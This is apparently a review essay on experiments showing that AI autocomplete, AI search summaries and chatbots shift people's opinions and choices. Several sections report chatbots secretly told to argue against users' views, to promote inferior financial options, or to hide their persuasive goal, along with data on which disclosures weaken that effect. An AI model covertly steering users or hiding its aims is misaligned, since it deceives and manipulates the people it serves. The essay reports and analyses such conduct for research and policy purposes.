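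In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their views weeks before the writing task. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. When one participant typed "In my view", the model continued with an argument that the death penalty violates the American constitution. Participants who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier views towards the model's position, but the control group did not. The shift therefore can't come from initial differences between the groups, and it isn't limited to topics on which people have weak opinions.

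Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most disagreed that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers expected a warning to help, because similar warnings have reduced the influence of misinformation. They told some participants about the bias before the task and others straight afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift; "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The researchers divided 1,097 people among several conditions, so they could have missed a small reduction, but they would probably have noticed if a warning had removed most of the effect.

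This result fits poorly with the prediction that people resist influence once they know about it. Perhaps people can't apply a general warning to a particular suggestion while they are writing a sentence. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team wonders whether a warning only works if it appears next to the biased suggestion as the writer reads it.

About 30% of the participants with autocomplete in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, and their views shifted too. These people selected themselves, so comparing them with the whole control group is not randomised. But the selection probably makes the effect look smaller. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions, so a group that accepted none should contain a larger share of opponents of the model's position than the control group does. The people who accepted none still ended up with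 views closer to the model's, which suggests that reading the suggestions is enough to produce some of the effect.

### From recalling ideas to judging them

*Reactive Writers* helps explain how a suggestion can matter even when the writer rejects it. The researchers had 19 people write about social media with an assistant whose suggestions leaned to one side. They then replayed each session, pausing at key moments to ask the writer what they had been thinking. They also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues.

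A writer working without an assistant pauses to search her memory, settle on a point and put it into words. With inline completion, a suggestion appears during that pause. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one participant recalled. Writers then decided whether they agreed with the suggestion, which took less effort than thinking of a point themselves. Many accepted any suggestion that did not contradict their views. One participant who had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". After accepting a sentence, writers often reworded it or added an example from their own lives, but they usually kept its main idea.

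Most participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or change any sentence, but they could not control which ideas the model suggested. Trust grew with use, and two participants began to press tab without reading the whole suggestion. Three others found the assistant so intrusive that they resisted it, one by typing too fast for suggestions to appear.

The logs show that participants with an assistant accepted about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. The researchers calculated that the natural pauses of people who wrote alone would have left suggestions on screen for only 72 seconds, so participants with an assistant seem to have spent about 40 extra seconds reading and judging suggestions.

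Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of mentioning it in their essays, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words, compared with those who saw none. These figures overstate the model's influence because the model continues what the writer has begun, so someone who brings up bullying will see more suggestions about it. The differences between the randomly assigned groups are stronger evidence. For instance, addiction and distraction took up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the essays written with it, a larger share than in essays written alone.

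The model's suggestions could determine what users wrote about even when users disagreed with them. One participant disliked the positive suggestions so much that they wrote rebuttals. Similarly, a school board member who rejects every suggested sentence supporting testing might spend her email answering the model's arguments and never make her own.

### Why views change

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, but named three kinds of self-persuasion that would fit the results. The first is cognitive dissonance. The second is that people infer their views from their own text, as an observer would. The third, which psychologists call biased scanning, is that writing for one side makes that side's arguments come to mind more easily when people answer the survey question.

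The list of arguments changed people's views less than the autocomplete did, so good arguments alone do not explain the autocomplete's influence. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the model's views into their own text. But the autocomplete group may simply have paid more attention to the arguments. People could skim the list, and they read it before they needed it, whereas suggestions arrived one at a time, just when the writer was looking for something to say. A sharper test, modelled on the early role-playing experiment, would have one person write with the assistant while another watched the same session, including the suggestions, without writing. If the writer's views moved further, writing itself would be the likely cause.

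Jakesch and colleagues give another reason to doubt that arguments account for all of the model's influence. Participants' texts favoured the model's side from the first sentence, although arguments should persuade people gradually. This evidence is weak because a suggestion could appear before a participant had finished the first sentence, and because it concerns what participants wrote, not what they believed.

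Participants may also have changed their answers to please the researchers. Only about 14% of those in the social media experiment guessed that it might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, and the unrelated survey questions in the later study made guessing harder. The failed warnings are stronger evidence against this explanation. People who have just learned that an assistant is biased can easily guess that the researchers are testing whether it influences them. If participants had been trying to please the researchers, the warning should have made the shift larger or smaller, depending on what they thought the researchers hoped to find.

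Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or position one encounters, could explain why people moved toward the model's position without accepting any of its suggestions. But people who read the list saw the model's position before they started writing, which should have made it a strong anchor, and they moved less. None of these experiments tested anchoring separately.

Biased scanning fits the evidence best. It requires only that a writer spends several minutes thinking about considerations that mostly favour one side. The writer doesn't have to feel dissonance or accept any suggested text. Biased scanning also fits the essay-writing replication in 39 laboratories, whose results dissonance theory could not fully explain. If this explanation is right, the effect should be strongest right after writing and weaken as other considerations come back to mind.

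### Limits of the evidence

Neither study can confirm that prediction, because both measured views shortly after the writing task. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift was probably temporary. Repeated use might renew the shift, but neither study tested this. Each participant used the assistant only once, and the social media experiment took about six minutes on average.

The researchers also deliberately gave the models a strong lean. Makers of most completion tools say that they avoid overtly political content, and an ordinary model's lean would be weaker and less consistent. But a model can lean without being instructed to. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment with 118 Indians and Americans, in which inline suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more Western in style and content. The experiment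 doesn't show whether their values changed as well.

Jakesch and colleagues recruited their participants online and paid them $1.50 each. Six in ten leaned liberal. People who write a post for a small fee have less reason to choose their words carefully than a board member whose colleagues will hold her to what she sends, so they may accept more suggestions. These experiments also used older models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), and newer ones might write suggestions that are more convincing or fit the writer's text better.

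Naaman told Science News that a biased model used by many people could decide an election, since "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". The experiments can't support a figure like that, because they measured opinions on issues, not votes, and an average shift of half a point can happen without anyone changing sides.

### Designs that ask more of the writer

If suggestions steer people by interrupting their thinking, a tool could delay suggestions until the writer knows what she wants to say. *Reactive Writers* recommends keeping inline completion for moments when the writer's direction is clear and putting suggestions that introduce a new topic or stance in a sidebar, preferably with alternatives. The researchers did not test these recommendations. Naaman himself similarly waits to use AI until he has written down his own thoughts.

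Arnold and Kim (2025), in *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, propose tools that can't produce text without continual decisions by the writer. They describe the aim with a ratio:

amplification = information in the text the system produces ÷ information the user puts in

A request for a whole essay has high amplification, because a short prompt yields many paragraphs. In one of Arnold and Kim's prototypes, the user builds the model's answer a word or short phrase at a time, choosing from a few options or typing something else. For example, an editor revising an encyclopedia article about a book can continue with "revolutionized", "presents" or "is", and picks "presents" because it doesn't exaggerate. Another prototype only highlights places where the writer might change a word, and shows a possible alternative when she points at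 one. Arnold and Kim have tried both prototypes only informally, and they acknowledge that people who think carefully about suggestions might still adopt the opinions in them.

Shortening the suggestions is an easier change. *Who Owns the Text?* recommends this, along with letting writers accept each suggestion in small steps. Even though its experiment capped the length of suggestions, participants took 28 to 30% of their text from the AI, and their sense of ownership fell but did not disappear. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which paragraph-long suggestions reduced writers' sense of ownership more than single sentences did. The experiments it cites also found that writers felt more ownership when they had to work the suggestions into the text themselves.

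A different approach is to tell writers more about the model. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 Indians and Americans each wrote two short texts, on subjects such as a favourite food, with inline suggestions of up to ten words. Some first saw charts of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international values survey. The AI's share of the text was 23.8% in the group that only saw these charts and 36.4% in the group that saw none. Two other groups also answered the survey themselves before writing, and one of these saw its answers next to the AI's. Their reliance on the AI was not significantly lower than that of the group without charts. The researchers counted each person's two texts as separate observations, so the main result is less certain than it looks.

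Most of the suggestions were unrelated to the values in the charts, so the charts may have been a general reminder to people to do their own writing. Such a reminder could reduce how much AI text people use without protecting their views, since participants' views in the study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues shifted even when they accepted no suggestions.

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tested help shown beside the text instead of at the cursor. Their 47 participants wrote about a short story. A complete AI answer made their wording noticeably more like the AI's, while a bullet-point outline had no clear effect. But the complete answer always came with an analytical task and the outline with a creative one, so the tasks may explain the difference. In a follow-up, four students used an editor that continuously scored how similar their draft was to the AI text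 they had consulted. One rewrote passages to lower the score, while another decided after seeing it that they could rely on the AI more.

These studies measured how much AI text people used or how much they felt the text was theirs, but not whether their views changed. If people are persuaded by arguments they have worked out themselves, a tool that makes them rephrase and develop each suggestion might strengthen both their sense of authorship and their belief in the model's position. Showing several suggestions that support different sides would avoid this problem, because writers would then be developing an argument they had chosen over the alternatives.

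## Experiments with AI summaries

Unlike a completion tool, which suggests arguments to a writer, an AI summary only reports what other people have written. It can still steer its readers, because what it leaves out, what it puts first and the tone it uses can each favour one side.

### Omission, order and tone

Suppose the school board receives 200 comments from parents, averaging 150 words each. A 150-word summary has one word for every 200 in the comments, so even an unbiased model has to leave out nearly everything. Suppose 104 parents want to keep the tests as a fair way to compare schools, and 96 want to drop them. Of those 96, 60 describe anxious children, 24 mention the cost, and 12 say the tests don't accommodate disabled pupils.

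A model could write, "Most parents want to keep the tests as a fair way to compare schools. Some have concerns about stress and cost." It could also write, "Nearly half of the parents want to abolish the tests, and many describe anxious children. A narrow majority would keep them." Neither summary contains a false statement, but the first uses "most" for 52% of parents, mentions opponents second, and reduces the descriptions of anxious children to "concerns about stress". Both omit the 12 comments about disabled pupils.

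Models also leave things out even when told to include everything. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini summarise the top five results for each of ten searches in a social science database. The instructions required it to mention every result and add nothing of its own. The researchers found two cases of omitted results and three of guesswork, and rated five of the ten summaries as fully correct. Another model, Llama 4 Scout, omitted nothing but got study numbers wrong in four cases.

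### One-sided summaries on a search page

Before search engines added AI summaries, they displayed short extracts from websites above their results. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) cites research in which these "featured snippets" shifted people's attitudes on debated topics. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested the AI version in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed twelve results in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. A fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had told GPT-4o to stress only the benefits or only the harms in each summary.

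The model used only the headlines and extracts on the page, so every group had access to the same claims. One summary of the raw milk results covered digestion, allergies, the immune system and nutrients, but left out the dangerous bacteria described elsewhere on the page.

Participants then rated the product or practice on three six-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial. The average rating was 3.43 without a summary, 3.81 with a summary of benefits and 3.05 with a summary of harms. After adjustment for topic, familiarity and trust in AI, these shifts were 0.25 and 0.27 SD. They are slightly larger than the shifts in Jakesch and colleagues' social media experiment, but the topics differ too much to rank the two interfaces.

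The summaries of harms also made people less willing to do things like drink raw milk (by 0.21 SD) and moved their views on policy (by 0.23 SD). The summaries of benefits had no detectable effect on either outcome. Xu and colleagues still count both predictions as confirmed because they tested the two kinds of summary jointly, and a joint test can be significant when only one kind has an effect. They chose this test after registering their plans. The results also don't show that harms persuade people more than benefits do, since the difference between the two effects was not significant for any outcome.

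Placing the summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than placing it in the middle, but position had no significant effect on intentions or policy views. Based on the group averages, a summary of benefits in the middle shifted attitudes about two-thirds as far as one at the top, and a summary of harms about half as far. The model's selection of content therefore affected attitudes at least as much as the summary's position.

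People who said they knew little about the topic were more influenced by the summaries of benefits. On some outcomes, both kinds of summary had a stronger effect on people who trusted AI more. But participants reported their knowledge and trust after viewing the page, so the summary may have affected their answers.

About 19% of participants were wrong about whether the page had contained an AI summary, and leaving them out did not change the main results. Nobody asked participants whether the summary was one-sided, so the experiment provides less evidence about how many noticed the lean. Participants trusted summaries of benefits about as much as summaries of harms.

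The experiment also had no group that saw a balanced summary, so it measures the effect of adding a one-sided summary, not of replacing a balanced one with it. Repetition may explain some of the effect, since people who saw a summary of harms could read about the same harms twice.

### How often ordinary summaries change the tone

In that experiment, the researchers told the model to take a side. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how often summaries alter a text when nobody asks for it, in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. They had six models summarise 1,000 media interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative:

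framing change rate = summaries with a different label from the original ÷ all summaries

To check whether summaries neglected later text, they split each original into three equal parts and scored the summary's similarity to each part, with 1 as the highest possible score. They counted a summary as favouring the beginning if it scored more than 0.05 higher for the first part than for the middle.

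On average, 26.4% of the summaries changed the tone and 10.1% favoured the beginning. The first version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (July 2025), reported 21.9% and 5.9% for four models. The averages rose because the researchers added two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, after a peer reviewer asked about them. These changed the tone of 46% and 42% of the interviews, compared with 22 to 26% for the older models. All six are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates may not hold for the models people use now.

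A model leans only if it changes tone in a consistent direction. According to the breakdown in the first version, GPT-3.5 made 7.9% of the product reviews more positive and 8.1% more negative. About seven in ten of its changes turned a positive or negative review into a neutral summary. The two Llama models had a similar pattern, while Phi-3-mini made reviews more negative about twice as often as more positive. Most of these models thus moved opinions toward neutral more than they favoured a side. This can still help one side if the other feels more strongly, as the parents of anxious children might.

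Some of the measured changes are probably labeling errors by GPT-4o-mini, whose labels matched the customer's star rating for 92% of 500 reviews. If its errors on reviews and on their summaries were unrelated, its labels would show a change in up to 15% of faithful summaries, which is about the rate found for GPT-3.5 and the Llama models on product reviews. The true rate of false changes is likely to be lower, because a review that is hard to label tends to have a summary that is hard to label in the same way.

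Not every change is a distortion. In one example, a customer praises a tablet at length, then lists its faults and decides to return it. GPT-3.5's summary mentioned all three. This counts as a change from neutral to negative, although the summary arguably captures the customer's verdict. One peer reviewer objected that summarising always involves such choices, and that nobody can tell whether the models do worse than people without human-written summaries to compare. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a product review should keep the customer's judgement, and that an interview has no unimportant parts. The editor overseeing the peer review accepted the first point but not the second, since there would be no reason to summarise a text whose parts all mattered equally.

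A model's tendency to favour the beginning of its input could matter more for the school board than for a shopper. If the software gives the model the 200 comments in the order they arrived, well-organised groups that write early may get extra weight. The study used single texts, so it does not show whether this happens with collections of comments.

The researchers also tried 18 remedies, and none worked everywhere. For example, making one Llama model less likely to use negative words reduced its framing change rate on product reviews from 14.5% to 13.6%, but the share of summaries that favoured the beginning rose from 7.0% to 18.4%.

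### A test with buyers

In the first version of the paper, the researchers assumed that changes in tone affect decisions. After peer reviewers asked for evidence, the team recruited 70 people to read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Summary readers chose the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. This is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 60%, although the published abstract describes summary readers as "32% more likely" to buy. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, participants chose between two manufacturers of the same product, which would mean the original reviews left them almost evenly split.

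This is a very large effect, but the researchers selected summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes the examples as extreme. In the first version's data, only about 4% of product reviews changed in this way. If each such summary raised purchases by 32 points and all others had no effect, the average increase would be a little over 1 point. Summaries that make products sound worse would offset some of that increase. The test is better evidence of what a shop could achieve by instructing a model to write flattering summaries than of how much ordinary summaries influence shoppers.

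### How often people open the sources

The buyers who read a summary did not see the original review. Outside an experiment, people can usually check the original, and the best evidence on how often they do comes from search engines. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. An AI summary appeared in 18% of them. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

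These figures can't show that the summaries caused the difference. Google added summaries to 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words, and people who ask a simple question may need fewer clicks even without a summary.

Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a field experiment, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, in which 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed Google's AI summaries, called AI Overviews, and moved the other results up to fill the gap. When Google produced an overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension had removed it. The share of searches with no outside click was 72% with the overview and 54% without it. The two groups behaved alike on searches for which Google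 produced no overview, as expected if the overviews caused the difference.

The reduction occurred only when the overview was at the top of the page. But Google decides where to place the overview, so searches where it appears lower may differ in other ways. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the overviews attracted only about 8% of all clicks.

More than 95% of participants in both groups noticed no change to their search pages or were unsure, and removing the overviews did not affect participants' satisfaction with their searches. If people can go two weeks without noticing that the overviews are gone, they would probably also miss a change in the overviews' tone.

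With fewer clicks, fewer people see the full texts behind a summary, but neither study measured what people believed afterwards. Over half of searches led to no outside click even without an overview, so many people were already relying on headlines and extracts. How people use summaries also depends on the task. The 30 people who tested an academic search engine for Schott and colleagues rarely expanded its AI summaries and clicked on only slightly fewer results when summaries were available. They were looking for documents, whereas many Google users only want an answer. A board member who has to justify her vote may behave more like these testers.

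### Mock pages and real searches

Ordinary search summaries are unlikely to list only the benefits of raw milk, so the mock pages used by Xu and colleagues probably had more influence than a typical summary would. Their results better indicate what would happen if a real summary were just as one-sided, through an error or on someone's instructions.

Even then, the effect in real searches could be smaller. The participants were paid to look at the page and spent about 100 seconds on it, while someone doing their own search might scroll past the summary. The participants could not favour a source they trusted, because the researchers had invented all the web addresses. They also answered the questions immediately, so the experiment didn't measure whether the shift lasted. The lack of working links probably matters less, because 72% of the real searches with an overview ended without a click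 to an outside site.

Other features of the experiment could have made the measured effect smaller than the effect on real users. Every participant had four results for the opposite side on the same page, and everyone in the comparison group saw a balanced set of results. A person who reads an overview and leaves may see nothing that contradicts it. Real users also choose their own topics, often because they know little about them, and unfamiliarity with a topic increased the influence of the summaries of benefits. An equally one-sided summary therefore probably has an immediate effect larger than 0.25 SD on someone who reads only the overview.

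Xu and colleagues have since run a study with clickable results. A more realistic test would use a browser extension, like the one Agarwal and Sen built, to randomly vary the slant of real overviews, then measure people's views weeks later.

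## Experiments with chat, open and covert

In a chat, a model can argue openly for a position, and the user can argue back. Such argument has strong effects in experiments, even though persuasion knowledge (people's understanding of how others try to persuade them) should make it weak.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments that included 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human persuader. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

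The researchers tried to give the humans a fair chance. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the policy issues themselves. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's position, compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
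| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues, and typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 |
| AI held to the debaters' speed and length | None | About 9.7 |
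| AI without limits | None | About 13 |

Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment involved money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. People may give away an unexpected pound more easily than their own money, so the difference between Claude and the canvassers is more informative than the amounts themselves.

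### The quantity of information

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, but their enjoyment of the conversation fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

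But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that they still made fewer than five. Yet they were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long, instant replies may also give people less opportunity to think of objections.

Telling a model to rely on information doesn't always make it more persuasive either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, told four models either simply to persuade or to persuade with facts and evidence. The second instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 to 13 percentage points and slightly increased the effects of the other three models. This doesn't refute the explanation based on the quantity of facts, since a model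 told to use facts may not use more of them, but it shows that the same prompt can affect models differently.

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that the partner had made things up. A chatbot that gives the school board member ten reasons to keep standardised tests may therefore persuade her even if three are false.

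When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If it had kept shrinking by 60% a month, only 1% would have been left after five months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found about 14%. The studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough.

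### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Few people outside experiments spend 15 minutes debating policy with a chatbot, so Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested how much a chatbot could persuade people during everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever that policy came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

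The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD (1 percentage point), while the open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD (21 points). The larger effect is consistent with earlier results. Chen and colleagues measured the share of people who supported a policy and found average effects of 20 points on university fees for illegal immigrants and 14 points on the minimum wage.

The covert effect is small enough to be due to chance. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two such groups has a margin of error of almost 0.09 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow the margin. The true effect could be zero or a few times the estimate, but is very unlikely to be near 0.36.

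The open conversation exposed people to much more persuasion than the covert one. It was devoted to the policy, while the covert chatbot could discuss the policy only when users brought it up. The roughly tenfold difference in effect may therefore not be due to covertness alone.

The interpretation of the covert result depends on how often people raised the topic, as two hypothetical cases show. Suppose only one person in eleven ever raised it, and the covert arguments moved those few people as far as the open conversation moved everyone in its group. The average effect would be about 0.033 SD, almost exactly the measured effect, even though covertness had not weakened the arguments. Suppose instead that everyone raised the topic once a week. The chatbot would have had eight opportunities with each person, and each would have added only about 0.004 SD, roughly 1/85 of the effect of the open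 conversation. The two averages fit both cases equally well, and choosing between them requires knowing how many people raised the topic and how often.

Timing probably favoured the open conversation too. It took place after the eight weeks of ordinary use, while a covert argument from the first week had almost two months to fade. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as the AI's effect did in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 0.05 SD would remain after several months, which is close to the covert figure.

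### Covert advice on a choice

Hidden persuasion can be strong when people ask for help with a decision. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about financial problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three inferior ones. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. These advisers increased the share of people who preferred that option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial problems and up to 20 points in the emotional ones.

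Few participants seem to have noticed the adviser's hidden goal. In the financial problems, 87% called the adviser with the hidden goal helpful, as did 79% when it also used established influence tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. These ratings are an imperfect measure of whether participants noticed, since a user might suspect a bias and still find the advice useful.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points, while one that promoted the better fund increased them by over 20. Participants also followed advice from a human with a financial incentive, but significantly less often.

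Everyone in these experiments discussed the relevant question with the chatbot and then answered it, so their exposure was more direct than in the eight-week study. They also had less reason to hold on to an earlier view, since few people have firm preferences among imaginary funds. A covert chatbot might therefore do little to change the board member's long-held opinion of testing but considerably influence which publisher's test she recommends.

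### Disclosing the source or the goal

To isolate the effect of openness, researchers have to keep the conversation the same and change only what people know about it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) did this with 1,500 British adults. Each participant chatted with the same model about one of 60 policy issues, and the model argued for an assigned position without revealing its goal. The researchers presented the chat to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

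One group saw no label. A second saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both stating that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same label, but the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to hide its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI label. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Quoting the instructions reduced the increase to 6.3 points. The experiment had no group with a neutral conversation, so the three increases only compare people with their own earlier answers. The differences between the groups are more reliable because participants were assigned at random.

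The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98 to 99% of participants knew that they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of those who had seen no label falsely remembered one. Experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) suggest that such a label could even make a chatbot more persuasive. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed that they came from another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people said there was little point in arguing with an AI because it has no real opinions or can't change them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite other research in which it made little difference whether people believed their partner was an AI or a human.

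Knowing the chatbot's goal reduced the shift, apparently by making people argue. Participants who had read the instructions reported more counterarguing, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot as colder, although they were hardly any angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label, so leaving early does not explain the smaller shift. Outside an experiment, they might have left or never replied.

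These results qualify the usual reading of the eight-week study. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that persuasion became weaker when they made it more obvious and kept everything else the same, but in the eight-week study the more obvious persuasion was about ten times as strong. The most likely explanation is that the open conversation, despite being obvious, succeeded because it was longer and focused on the policy. An experiment could test this by having a chatbot argue about the policy with everyone for the same amount of time, openly with some people and covertly with others.

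Disclosing a motive does not always work. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot influenced people just as much when it came from a bank with a disclosed interest in the outcome. Warnings did not reduce the shift in views caused by biased completions, and in Salvi and colleagues' study, a label barely reduced purchases of sponsored books. The card that worked was unusually specific. It told people which side the chatbot would take and how it would argue, which they could use while reading each reply. It also revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal, which may have aroused more suspicion than the goal itself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the parts of the card only together, and they caution that people may get used to such notices.

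Some participants may also have changed their minds but hidden it, since people who have just read that a chatbot will try to persuade them may not want to admit that it succeeded. A follow-up weeks later, or a choice with real consequences, would help show how much of the reduction was genuine.

### Why everyday politics looks different

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. Their argument relies on the distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, which Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) build into their estimates in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. People have to receive a message before they can accept it, and survey experiments pay them to receive it, so these experiments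 mainly measure acceptance.

Only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in the journal *Science*. Several campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections had chatbots text voters. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, according to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). Even if each reply had led to a conversation as effective as the open one in the eight-week study, support among all targeted voters would have risen by only about a third of a percentage point. A chatbot can therefore be as persuasive as experiments suggest without visibly changing an election.

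Tadepalli goes further and argues that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of this, but polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also points out that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on influence operations attracted much of a real audience.

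The election results are weak evidence. Seeing an advertisement made with AI is different from talking to an AI, polls can be wrong for many reasons, and the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. The low reply rate is more convincing because it directly measures whether people reply, which experiments leave out.

Tadepalli also suspects that people who sign up for such studies don't hold their beliefs very strongly. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would never volunteer might respond differently, but the AI outperformed humans in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. Loosely held beliefs can't explain the main result of the eight-week study, because random assignment should have spread them evenly across the groups.

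Cost estimates lead to a similar conclusion. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that attention is harder to get than agreement. He cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and their colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the price of reaching people is included. Saving a quarter to a half would matter to a campaign but would hardly transform politics. The estimate comes from an older model that was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le later found that newer models were more persuasive than the advertisements, so the savings may now be larger.

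A campaign has to work to get people's attention, which gives them some protection from it. They have less of that protection from a chatbot they already use. The board member, for example, opens the chat herself and asks about the tests. However, a chatbot that nobody has told to take sides may not argue much. That would fit the results of *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, which found no detectable effect from ordinary conversations.

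There is therefore good evidence that surveys overstate the risk from campaigns that have to approach strangers, and from chatbots with a mild lean on subjects that users seldom raise. The conclusion is less certain for a popular chatbot whose owner instructs it to favour one side whenever users ask how to vote. Those users would be asking about a choice they were about to make, as people did in the experiments with covert advisers, though many would have firmer views than the people in those experiments.

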